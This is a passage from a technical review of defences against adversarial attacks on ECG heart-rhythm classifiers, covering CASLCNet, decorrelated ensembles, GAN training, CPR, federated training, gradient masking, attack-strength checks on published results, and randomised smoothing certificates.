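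where x is the list of features that reaches the unit, w is a list of learned values and b is a constant. If no feature changes by more than η, the largest difference between x and w cannot change by more than η either, and neither can u. A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. Stacking such layers preserves it, so if the leading diagnosis is ahead by 0.5, an attacker must change at least one feature by 0.25 or more to overturn it.

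CASLCNet's guarantee covers only changes to the features, so it does not certify robustness to changes in the ECG itself. The convolutional layers that compute the features have no such limit on how much they amplify a change, and a change of 0.01 in the signal may become a far larger change in a feature.

Chen, Si and colleagues also used misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). It penalises wrong predictions on attacked signals. It also penalises differences between the clean and attacked predictions, with more weight on signals that are already difficult for the network to classify. The training attacks used 10 PGD steps, with a budget of 0.1 on MIT-BIH and 0.01 on CPSC2018.

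On the MIT-BIH beats, CASLCNet did better than Ma and Liang's NSR network at most of the perturbation budgets tested, with the same data preparation and a 100-step PGD attack.

| MIT-BIH | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASLCNet | 92.4% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 85.3% | 53.3% | 23.2% |
| NSR | 93.3% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 39.0% | 22.0% |

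On CPSC2018, accuracy under PGD was 84.9% at a budget of 0.01, the same as on clean data, and 74.7% at 0.1, where the NSR network had fallen to 4%. MI-FGSM, which takes steps like those of PGD but follows a running average of past gradients, cut accuracy to 61.3% at a budget of 0.01. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so it is also at most 61.3% at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, regardless of the PGD results.

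The distance units are a plausible cause. Only the feature with the largest difference affects a unit's output, so most of the unit's gradients are exactly zero, which leaves PGD little information for choosing a perturbation. The NSR network scored 67.3% under PGD at 0.01. Nobody has reported its result under MI-FGSM, so it is unclear which of the two is more robust there.

The published scores, 91.03% for MIT-BIH and 83.01% for CPSC2018, are values of ACC_robust over budgets up to 0.1, which can be checked from the individual accuracies. Capping the CPSC2018 accuracies at 61.3% for budgets of 0.01 and above lowers the CPSC2018 score to at most about 74%. This is well above NSR's 47% over the same range, but the actual score could be lower.

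Both architectural changes helped under PGD. On CPSC2018, the residual network with MART had an ACC_robust of 31.9%. Adding the distance units raised it to 50.3%, adding channel suppression raised it to 76.1%, and adding both raised it to 83.0%. CASLCNet without adversarial training scored 46.8%, so much of the measured robustness again depended on training with attacked signals.

### Ensembles with different weaknesses

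An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Averaging helps against an attack only if the networks fail in different ways, but networks trained separately on the same task are often fooled by the same perturbation. Wiedeman and Wang tried to make three networks rely on different features.

Their first technique, decorrelation, trains the networks one after another. The first network trains normally, and its last hidden layer gives 64 features for every training recording. While the second network trains, a linear regression tries to predict one network's features from the other's. If R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains, the extra loss is approximately

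−log(1 − R²).

The measure is zero when the two sets of features have no linear relationship, and 2.3 when one explains 90% of the variance in the other. Wiedeman and Wang compare the third network with both earlier ones. To make the regression workable on batches of 64 recordings, they compress one set of features to 32 random combinations and draw new combinations for each batch. Training each network took almost six hours without decorrelation and about 10 minutes longer with it.

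The second technique, Fourier partitioning, is simpler. One network reads the whole signal, and the other two read filtered versions that contain different frequency bands. The two filtered signals add up to the original.

Wiedeman and Wang attacked each ensemble with 20 steps, switching to the next network at every step. These are the accuracies under PGD on the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data.

| Ensemble | Clean | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
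|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.2% | 15.1% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 25.8% | 9.6% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 76.8% | 58.6% | 41.7% | 23.7% |

Decorrelation alone barely helped at a budget of 10, and even with its gain at 50, the ensemble still misclassified 85% of recordings. It helped more when combined with adversarial training, where it added 16 points at a budget of 75 and 14 at 100 but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

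On the twelve-lead CPSC2018 data, decorrelation alone lowered accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.025 from 33.0% to 28.8%. Adversarial training raised it to 40.4% but cut clean accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4%, a much greater loss than Ma and Liang saw at similar training budgets. Wiedeman and Wang blame the limited size of the networks. They also used only attacked recordings in the extra two hours of training per network, whereas Ma and Liang mixed in clean ones.

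### Flagging what the ensemble cannot classify

Besides accuracy, Wiedeman and Wang wanted a way to identify recordings that the ensemble might misclassify, so that a clinician could read them. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks' probabilities. This difference is high when each network is confident but they disagree, and zero when they all give the same probabilities.

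Wiedeman and Wang scored each ensemble on how often it was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all thresholds for calling an answer uncertain. The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble did best by this measure. Under PGD at a budget of 50, it scored 67.7%, compared with 17.5% for separately trained networks. On clean recordings the two were almost equal, at 81.1% and 81.7%.

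They then simulated a clinic in which half the recordings were clean and the rest had been attacked at three budgets. The ensemble classified the cases with the most certain predictions and passed the others to clinicians, who were assumed to always be right. On CPSC2018, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble left the fewest errors overall.

Using an uncertainty check is more realistic than expecting a classifier to be right under every attack, but this attack was not designed to evade the check. It pushed each network away from the correct diagnosis without steering all three towards the same wrong one. An attacker who knew about the check would choose a single wrong label and try to make all three networks predict it. The results do not show whether the check would detect such an attack.

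### Generative models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce artificial data and a discriminator to tell that data from real data. In *ECG-ATK-GAN*, Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021) turned the discriminator into a heartbeat classifier. Its three outputs indicate whether a beat is real or generated, whether it has been attacked, and which type it is. The generator takes a clean or attacked beat, its label and some noise, and produces a slightly altered beat of the same type. The classifier therefore trains on a wider range of small distortions than the attacks alone provide.

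Hossain and colleagues ran six attacks on MIT-BIH beats from four classes, scaled to between 0 and 1. The PGD budget was 0.01. They report an accuracy of 99.2% on clean beats, 98.4% under PGD and 71.9% under HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label.

These accuracies are higher than the share of beats classified correctly. The sensitivities and class sizes in the same results imply that about 97.8% of clean beats were classified correctly, 96.5% under PGD and only 44% under HopSkipJump. The published figures are consistent with judging each beat as in or out of each of the four classes, then averaging the four accuracies. A normal beat mistaken for a premature one would count as wrong for two classes and right for the other two, so the reported error rate would be half the share of beats misclassified.

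A bigger problem is that Hossain and colleagues computed the attacked beats for both training and testing before they trained the classifier on the attacked training beats. The test therefore measures how well the classifier handles the kind of perturbation it has already seen. A white-box attacker would compute new perturbations from the trained classifier's gradients, as Shao and colleagues did. The poor result under HopSkipJump is also hard to interpret, because Hossain and colleagues describe those signals as very noisy, and the perturbations were probably much larger than 0.01.

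Generative models can also be used to create attacks. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) is about predicting a weakly pumping left ventricle in children with congenital heart disease. An encoder compresses each ECG into a short code, PGD perturbs the code, and a decoder turns the result back into an ECG. Because the decoder has learned to produce plausible heartbeats, the attacked signals should look more natural than those from PGD on the raw samples. However, limiting the change to the code does not set a limit in millivolts on the change to the ECG. A small change to the code could alter the height of a whole wave, and so alter the sign of disease.

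### CPR: separating the heartbeat from the background

*CPR* starts from the idea that networks are fragile because they use parts of the trace that have nothing to do with disease. It splits each ECG into two codes. The content code is meant to hold the disease-related shape of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and the style code is meant to hold everything else. A mask marks where the waves are. Training combines several demands:

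- A decoder must rebuild the waves from both codes together, and the background from the style code alone.
- The two codes must be uncorrelated.
- If the decoder combines the content of one recording with the style of another, the content code of the new signal must match the original content.
- The content code must stay nearly the same after a one-step gradient attack.

The last demand is a cheap form of adversarial training, so *CPR* is less of an alternative to it than the causal language suggests.

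On PTB-XL, *CPR* reports F1 scores and AUROC, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Clean F1 | F1 under SAP | AUROC under SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
| Median filter before the network | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| *CPR* | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Adversarial training with SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

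Adversarial training was clearly the most robust defence, though training used the same kind of attack as the test. Jia and Liao's SCAR results suggest that this protection may not extend to PGD.

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. It can certify robustness, usually in the L2 norm, but it multiplies the computing time for every ECG. *CPR* needs only one pass through the network, so it should be much faster for the same F1, although the paper reports no running times. An adversarially trained network also needs only one pass, so the case for *CPR* over adversarial training depends on *CPR* needing less computation to train, but the paper reports no training times either.

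*CPR* matches the F1 score of randomised smoothing under SAP. It claims to match smoothing's "certified robustness", but provides no certificate of its own. It proves that, for a simplified linear encoder, training with a penalty on large weights prevents any change outside the mask from affecting the content code. The proof does not cover changes to the waves inside the mask, which SAP can also make.

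The elaborate training may also be unnecessary, because a simpler version that only separates the two codes reached an F1 of 0.608 under SAP, against 0.613 for the full method in the same test. Removing the consistency constraints from the full method lowered its score to 0.273, well below that of standard training.

The mask also has a possible medical drawback, because some diagnoses depend on the signal between the waves. In AF, for example, a fine irregular ripple often replaces the P wave, and a network that ignores the background might miss it.

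### Training across hospitals

Hospitals often cannot pool their patients' ECGs. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to sites with more data, and sends the average back for another round of training. Çelik and Güllü (2025), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on ECG Classification in Federated Learning via Adversarial Training*, added adversarial training at each site.

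They divided the MIT-BIH training beats among 10 simulated sites. In each of 10 rounds, five randomly chosen sites trained for five epochs on their own beats and on copies attacked with PGD. Each beat had 180 samples, scaled to between 0 and 1. The test attack took 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a common value in work on images with 256 brightness levels.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
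|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 98.4% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 7.5% |
| Federated, with attacked beats | 97.6% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 46.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 60 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy somewhat overstates the result, because about 83% of all MIT-BIH beats are normal. On clean beats, adversarial training lowered the F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, from 0.93 to 0.89. The defended network's F1 score under PGD was 0.80.

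The Carlini-Wagner result is weaker partly because that attack has no fixed budget and may have changed the beats by more than 0.031. The 46.7% therefore does not prove that the PGD figure is too high.

The experiment shows that adversarial training still works when a server only averages weights. It is less informative about real hospitals, which have different patients and equipment, because all ten sites used data from the same 47 people. It also did not test the threat specific to federated learning, in which a dishonest site sends harmful weights to the server.

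### Why most of the scores cannot be compared

The table lists one or two representative results for each defence. The last column gives the score of the same study's undefended model under the same attack. A dash means the study does not report this score.

| Defence | Dataset | Scaling | Attack and steps | Budget | Clean | Attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distillation | PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | Stored units (probably) | PGD, 20 | 10 | about 86% | 81.2% | 39.1% |
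| Decorrelated ensemble | PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | Stored units (probably) | PGD, 20 | 10 | 84.4% | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| Decorrelated ensemble, adversarially trained | PhysioNet/CinC 2017 | Stored units (probably) | PGD, 20 | 10 | 80.1% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| Decorrelated ensemble, adversarially trained | CPSC2018 | −1 to 1 | PGD, 20 | 0.025 | 58.1% | 45.9% | 33.0% |
| CASLCNet | CPSC2018 | −1 to 1 | PGD, 100 | 0.01 | 84.9% | 84.9% | – |
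| CASLCNet | CPSC2018 | −1 to 1 | MI-FGSM, 100 | 0.01 | 84.9% | 61.3% | – |
| CASLCNet | MIT-BIH, five classes, balanced | 0 to 1 | PGD, 100 | 0.1 | 92.4% | 85.3% | – |
| ECG-ATK-GAN | MIT-BIH, four classes | 0 to 1 | PGD, – | 0.01 | 97.8% (recalculated) | 96.5% (recalculated) | – |
| Federated adversarial training | MIT-BIH, five classes | 0 to 1 | PGD, 20 | 0.031 | 97.6% | 94.8% | 35.1% |
| *CPR* | PTB-XL | – | SAP, – | – | F1 0.793 | F1 0.632 | F1 0.532 |

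The first three rows are the closest match between studies because they share the data, basic network, perturbation budget and number of steps. Plain adversarial training scored 78.6% in both studies, but the undefended scores differ by almost 28 points. Three networks are harder to fool than one, and an attack that alternates between them takes only six or seven steps on each. The two groups also used different test recordings. Given these differences, the four-point gap between adversarial distillation and the adversarially trained ensemble means little.

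The results for the three MIT-BIH defences are not directly comparable. A classifier that labelled every beat normal would score 20% on CASLCNet's balanced test set, about 83% on Çelik and Güllü's and 91% on Hossain and colleagues'. The attack budgets also differ by a factor of ten. ECG-ATK-GAN's 96.5% is the highest score under attack in the table, but it is one of the least informative, partly because it does not come from an attack on the finished classifier.

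On CPSC2018, the undefended ensemble kept 33% at a budget of 0.025, while Ma and Liang's undefended network kept less than 1% at 0.01. The ensemble itself is unlikely to be that much more robust. Ma and Liang's attack took 100 steps on a single network, which probably explains much of the difference.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Training on attacked signals brought the largest gain wherever a study measured its effect separately, except in CASLCNet, where the architecture mattered about as much under PGD. None of the other techniques was close to an adequate substitute for this training.

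### Foundation models

All of these tests used fairly small networks trained for one task, not large pretrained foundation models. A brief search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no white-box attack on an ECG foundation model, but the search was far from exhaustive and may have missed one.

Recent benchmarks measure properties other than adversarial robustness. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares four families of ECG foundation models on datasets from Europe, Asia and the Americas. It freezes each model, extracts features from the ECGs, and trains five simple classifiers on those features. It then measures F1 and checks whether the same features matter in every dataset. A feature that is useful in every dataset may still change completely under a perturbation of 0.01 mV, so this check cannot replace testing the models under attack.

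A white-box test would be straightforward for models with published weights. If the simple classifier is a logistic regression or a small neural network, the attacker would compute gradients through it and the foundation model together. Decision trees, which *Looking Beyond Accuracy* also uses, have no useful gradients, so the attacker could instead look for the smallest change to the ECG that moves the foundation model's features far from their original values. Such a change might disrupt every diagnostic tool built on the same foundation model. Separately trained classifiers share this risk to a lesser degree.

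Pretraining could increase or decrease robustness. One of the four families, ECG-JEPA, learns to predict the features of hidden parts of the signal instead of the raw samples, so that it ignores noisy detail. That might make it less sensitive to small perturbations. But the image experiments on input length suggest that large inputs can make a network more vulnerable, and twelve-lead recordings are long.

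## How far the reported robustness figures can be trusted

The accuracies under attack reported so far are upper limits on robust accuracy. The true figure may be lower, and only a better attack can show by how much. A certificate gives a lower limit. For example, if a proof rules out every harmful perturbation for 40% of the signals, robust accuracy is at least 40%.

The two limits are equal for a linear classifier. In the earlier example with one heartbeat, FGSM brings the total to zero at a budget of about 0.0032, and no smaller perturbation can do so. For a deep network the limits can be far apart, because a failed attack may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack missed a perturbation that would have worked.

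It is also hard to compare defences by their accuracy under attack. If one network is 70% accurate and another 60% accurate under the same attack, the first may be more robust, or the attack may be missing more of the perturbations that would fool it.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack, so the network looks more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year of a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none had certified robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

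The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can cause the problem. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Rounding each ECG sample to the nearest 0.05 is one such step. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

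Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the signal or the network at random, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. Averaging the gradient over many random draws recovers a usable direction. Chen and colleagues used the same idea in *ECGadv* to make perturbations that work at any time shift. Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, which makes the derivative shrink towards zero or become very large.

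Masking tends to produce results that a near-perfect attack could not:

- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- Random noise causes errors on signals that the gradient attack failed to change.
- Accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows, or stays above chance at a huge budget.

CASLCNet, the network with distance units, is a milder case. On CPSC2018, its accuracy was much lower under MI-FGSM than under PGD, so PGD missed errors on at least 23% of the recordings. A study with none of these signs can still overestimate robustness if all its attacks fail for the same reason.

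### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, knowing how that defence works. For CASLCNet, the tester might replace each unit's maximum with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so that more than one feature contributes. Good adaptive attacks are hard to design. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

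AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same if a defence multiplies all its scores by a constant. The third attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth doesn't use gradients, and instead makes random changes and keeps those that help. A signal counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

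AutoAttack has become a common minimum test for image classifiers. It does not replace adaptive attacks, because a new defence may withstand all four of its attacks but fail against one tailored to it. Its random search changes square patches of an image, so an ECG version would need to change stretches of the signal instead.

ECG research has started to use parts of this standard. *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* uses APGD both to attack and to train networks that detect AF. Researchers tested most of the defences in the previous two sections only against PGD or SAP with hand-chosen settings.

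### Five checks on Ma and Liang's study

Ma and Liang's two papers contain enough numbers to apply most of the usual checks.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | What Ma and Liang report |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | The attack stopped too early | 20 and 100 steps on MIT-BIH, 100 on CPSC2018 |
| Random restarts | The attack began at an unlucky point | None |
| Suitable step size | The steps were too coarse or too short | A default of 0.01 |
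| Several losses | The attack maximised the wrong quantity | Cross-entropy |
| Gradient-free attack | The gradients misled the attack | SPSA on 810 MIT-BIH beats, none on CPSC2018 |

The accuracy of some networks depended heavily on the number of steps. Ma and Liang's workshop paper gives these accuracies, in per cent, for the convolutional MIT-BIH network with adversarial training at 0.3.

| PGD steps | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
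|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | 21 | 35 | 48 | 52 |
| 100 | 33 | 14 | 13 | 3 | 0 |

With 20 attack steps, accuracy more than doubles as the perturbation budget increases from 0.05 to 0.3. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. With 100 steps, the rise disappears and the network misclassifies almost every beat at 0.3.

Even 100 steps may be too few. On the NSR-trained MLP at a budget of 0.1, going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 69% to 61%, and Ma and Liang did not try more. In the later paper, the accuracy of one MLP still rises with the budget under a 100-step attack. After adversarial training at 0.25, it classified 44.60% of the validation beats correctly at a budget of 0.03 and 45.63% at 0.05. Since Ma and Liang used the same 17,511 beats at both budgets, the attack at 0.05 must have missed errors on at least 180 of them. Some CPSC2018 validation results also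 rise with the budget, by up to three recordings out of 45.

### Steps that are too long or too short

The default step of 0.01 is large for the small CPSC2018 budgets. At a budget of 0.001, a step that size would move nearly every sample from one edge of its allowed range to the other.

The workshop results suggest that Ma and Liang did not always start from the clean signal and take steps of 0.01. Twenty such steps can move a sample by at most 0.2, so the results for budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 would be identical, but the NSR convolutional network kept 45% accuracy at 0.2 and 26% at 0.3. The attack must have used longer steps or started from a random point within the budget. The CPSC2018 tests have a problem if only the starting point was random, but not if the step size scaled with the budget. The training and testing code is public, so anyone repeating the study can settle this by checking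 the step size at the smallest budgets.

An attack with steps that are too small can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Shao and colleagues tested their defences on the PhysioNet/CinC 2017 data with PGD budgets (the maximum change to any sample of the signal) from 5 to 25. Accuracy fell at first and then stayed constant, which they took as a sign of robustness. But their attack appears to have taken 20 steps of size 1, so it could not move any sample by more than 20. Raising the budget from 20 to 25 therefore could not change the result for any network, robust or not. Accuracy could level off at even smaller budgets, because the sign of the gradient changes during the attack and many samples would move much less than 20. Repeating the test with a step size proportional to the budget would show whether accuracy still levels off.

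### Where the smooth attack beats PGD

SAP offers a further check. Its perturbations stay within the same budget as PGD's, so if accuracy is lower under SAP, PGD missed errors.

Ma and Liang ran SAP for 100 steps and describe it as the weaker attack. It was weaker on the standard, Jacobian and NSR networks, but not on most of the adversarially trained ones. The table gives percentage accuracy for the MIT-BIH MLPs, with PGD first and SAP second.

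| Training | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.7 / 82.6 | 18.7 / 41.1 | 1.9 / 20.4 | 0.0 / 1.6 |
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 81.0 / 75.9 | 75.4 / 61.4 | 73.4 / 49.3 | 57.1 / 24.5 |
| Adversarial, at 0.2 | 68.7 / 42.0 | 60.8 / 31.9 | 58.6 / 23.3 | 51.0 / 11.7 |
| Jacobian, λ = 0.9 | 84.6 / 85.1 | 78.5 / 80.6 | 70.9 / 74.7 | 38.5 / 50.3 |
| NSR, β = 0.4 | 86.9 / 87.2 | 84.4 / 85.6 | 81.9 / 84.3 | 73.4 / 81.2 |

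With a budget of 0.05, PGD missed errors on at least 24% of the test beats for the MLP trained at 0.1. It also missed errors on CPSC2018, where the network adversarially trained at 0.05 classified 258 of the 450 recordings correctly under PGD at a budget of 0.01, but only 154 under SAP.

This comparison assumes that the SAP code kept the perturbation within the budget, as its published description requires. Results from the other networks support that assumption. If SAP had exceeded its budget, the standard network should also have done worse under SAP than under PGD, but it did much better. The convolutional MIT-BIH networks are less useful for this check because some of their clean accuracies differ between the PGD and SAP results, so the two sets of results may come from different trained networks.

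SAP may succeed because it averages the gradient over neighbouring samples. The adjustable numbers θ affect the loss only through the smoothed perturbation, so the gradient for each entry of θ is a weighted average of the gradients at nearby points in the signal. If adversarial training has left gradients that jump between positive and negative, PGD follows the jumps while SAP follows the slower trend. Tiwari's finding that slow perturbations do the most damage fits this explanation. Coarse steps could also have held PGD back, because smoothing lets SAP reach values between the two edges of the budget. Running PGD with smaller steps on the same networks would separate the two causes.

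### An attack without gradients

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It makes many slightly altered copies of a signal, measures how the output changes for each, and averages the results. Ma and Liang used 2,048 copies for each of 100 steps, or more than 200,000 per beat. Because this takes so much computation, they tested only 162 beats from each of the five classes.

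The convolutional networks gave these percentage accuracies, again with PGD first and SPSA second.

| Training | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 90 / 89 | 86 / 86 | 83 / 82 | 65 / 66 | 1 / 1 |
| Jacobian | 85 / 83 | 81 / 79 | 76 / 75 | 54 / 52 | 6 / 7 |
| NSR, β = 0.5 | 90 / 89 | 88 / 81 | 85 / 77 | 71 / 58 | 37 / 22 |

Comparing SPSA with PGD suggests that the NSR network relies on misleading gradients, although Ma and Liang concluded the opposite from its good performance under SPSA. SPSA has to estimate gradients, while PGD can compute them, so SPSA should rarely be the stronger attack. But at a budget of 0.1, the NSR network's accuracy was 13 points lower under SPSA than under PGD. The NSR-trained MLP also lost 10 points more under SPSA. The smaller test set does not explain these gaps, since sampling error is only about ±3.5 points and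 the other two convolutional networks scored almost the same under both attacks.

One possible cause is that NSR training penalises the slopes only at the training signals, so a network can keep the penalty low by being flat at those signals, even if it is steeper a short distance away. PGD uses the slope at a single point, whereas SPSA compares signals that differ by about 0.01 per sample and so detects the steeper slopes nearby.

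The loss may also matter. NSR training pushes the true diagnosis towards a score of 1 and the others towards 0, which with five classes gives the true diagnosis a probability of only about 40%. Cross-entropy then has a usable gradient, but it pushes up all four wrong scores almost equally, although the attacker needs only one of them to exceed the true score. A loss based on the gap between the true score and the highest wrong score would concentrate on raising that wrong score. SPSA attacks often use such a loss. Running PGD with it would take little compute and would show whether the loss or the gradients were at fault.

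### Which conclusions survive

The reported attacks on undefended networks can be trusted, because every error an attack finds is a real error. A stronger attack could only lower the measured robustness of these networks.

The ranking of the defences is much less secure. On single beats at a budget of 0.1, the NSR convolutional network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one under PGD (71% to 65%) but less accurate under SPSA (58% to 66%). The NSR network in the later paper used a different β and has no SPSA result, so its lead may also disappear under SPSA. Among the MLPs, the adversarially trained network has the larger hidden weakness. Its lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks at a budget of 0.1 is 24%, compared with 51% for the NSR network from the workshop paper.

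For CPSC2018, readers can take the lower of the PGD and SAP accuracies at each budget. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, at 0.01 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 63.6 | 22.4 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial, at 0.05 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 32.9 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 10.9 |
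| Jacobian, λ = 24 | 80.4 | 75.8 | 67.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| NSR, β = 1.0 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 67.3 | 30.2 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

Strong adversarial training loses most of its apparent advantage at large budgets. Under PGD alone, the network trained at 0.05 had the best ACC_robust over budgets up to 0.1, at 54%. With the lower accuracies, its ACC_robust falls to about 41%, below NSR at 47% and Jacobian regularisation at 49%. At a budget of 0.001, its figure is lower than the standard network's.

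These figures are still upper limits on robustness. A signal classified correctly under PGD may be misclassified under SAP, or vice versa, so the share classified correctly under both could be lower than either accuracy. Studies could avoid this uncertainty by publishing the result for each signal under each attack, so that others can count the signals classified correctly under every attack.

At small budgets, the advantage of the milder defences over no defence is better supported, because it persisted under two different attacks. At a budget of 0.01, the NSR network kept 67% under PGD and 82% under SAP. Both attacks use gradients, though, so given the SPSA results on single beats, the most useful next experiment is a gradient-free test of this network.

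### Sign-activation networks

Some networks have no useful gradients by design. In a sign-activation network, each unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 otherwise. A small change in the sum usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and training requires a gradient-free method. Yang and colleagues applied such networks to ECGs in 2020. Shao and colleagues describe them as immune to traditional white-box attacks, though less accurate than ordinary networks on some data.

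A classifier whose gradient is zero can still be vulnerable to small perturbations. If a sign unit is added after the total in the linear classifier with 187 weights of size 0.05, the gradient becomes zero and both FGSM and PGD fail. But the decision boundary has not moved, so the same perturbation of about 0.0032 still changes the sign of a total of 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can find this perturbation by ignoring the sign unit and using the gradient of the total.

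In a deeper network, the attacker can replace each sign unit with a smooth curve of similar shape when computing gradients, then test the result on the network with its real sign units. The attacker can also train an ordinary network to imitate the sign network and attack the imitation. Resistance to unmodified PGD is not evidence that a network would resist either method.

HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted labels, fooled the sign networks. The attack starts from a signal with the wrong label and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then uses small random changes to estimate which way the decision boundary faces, and repeats. According to Shao and colleagues, the resulting perturbations on the sign networks were visible. This is weak evidence of real robustness, because an easily fooled network should need only a small change, but HopSkipJump can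 also produce large perturbations when it estimates the boundary badly. Bad estimates are a particular risk when each signal has thousands of samples and the attack makes few queries. The available results therefore don't show whether these networks are robust or only hard to differentiate.

Shao and colleagues planned to test sign-activation networks under SAP. For their own defences, they used a similar label-only method, the boundary attack, but generated all the adversarial signals on undefended networks. The defended networks classified 88–92% of these signals correctly. Shao and colleagues did not attack the defended networks directly, because this kind of attack continues until the label is wrong, so accuracy would always be zero. The informative result in that case is the size of the perturbation, and the share of signals that needed a perturbation larger than 10 would have given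 an accuracy that could be compared with the PGD results.

### Randomised smoothing

Certificates don't depend on the strength of an attack because they cover every perturbation up to a given size. Exact methods determine whether any successful perturbation exists, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size or design.

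For a signal x, the smoothed classifier g outputs the diagnosis that a base classifier f gives most often when every sample of x has random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of that diagnosis under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of g cannot change under any perturbation whose L2 norm is smaller than

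R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is 0.23.

The proof is easiest to follow with two diagnoses. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. Some of the copies around x, a share of 1 − p_A, get the wrong diagnosis, but the attacker may be lucky about where they lie. In the worst case they all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the shift carries as many copies as possible across it. The share that still gets the right diagnosis is then

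Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ is the reverse conversion, from standard deviations to a probability. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). No other arrangement of the errors is worse, so the guarantee holds for any f. With the numbers above, changing all 187 samples of a beat by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.137. At least 83% of the noisy copies keep the right diagnosis, and g gives the same answer.

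Because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it from many noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%. It also applies only to g, and the original network f remains as easy to attack as before.

More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the signal. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3.0, with 44% clean accuracy.

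### What a certificate would require on an ECG

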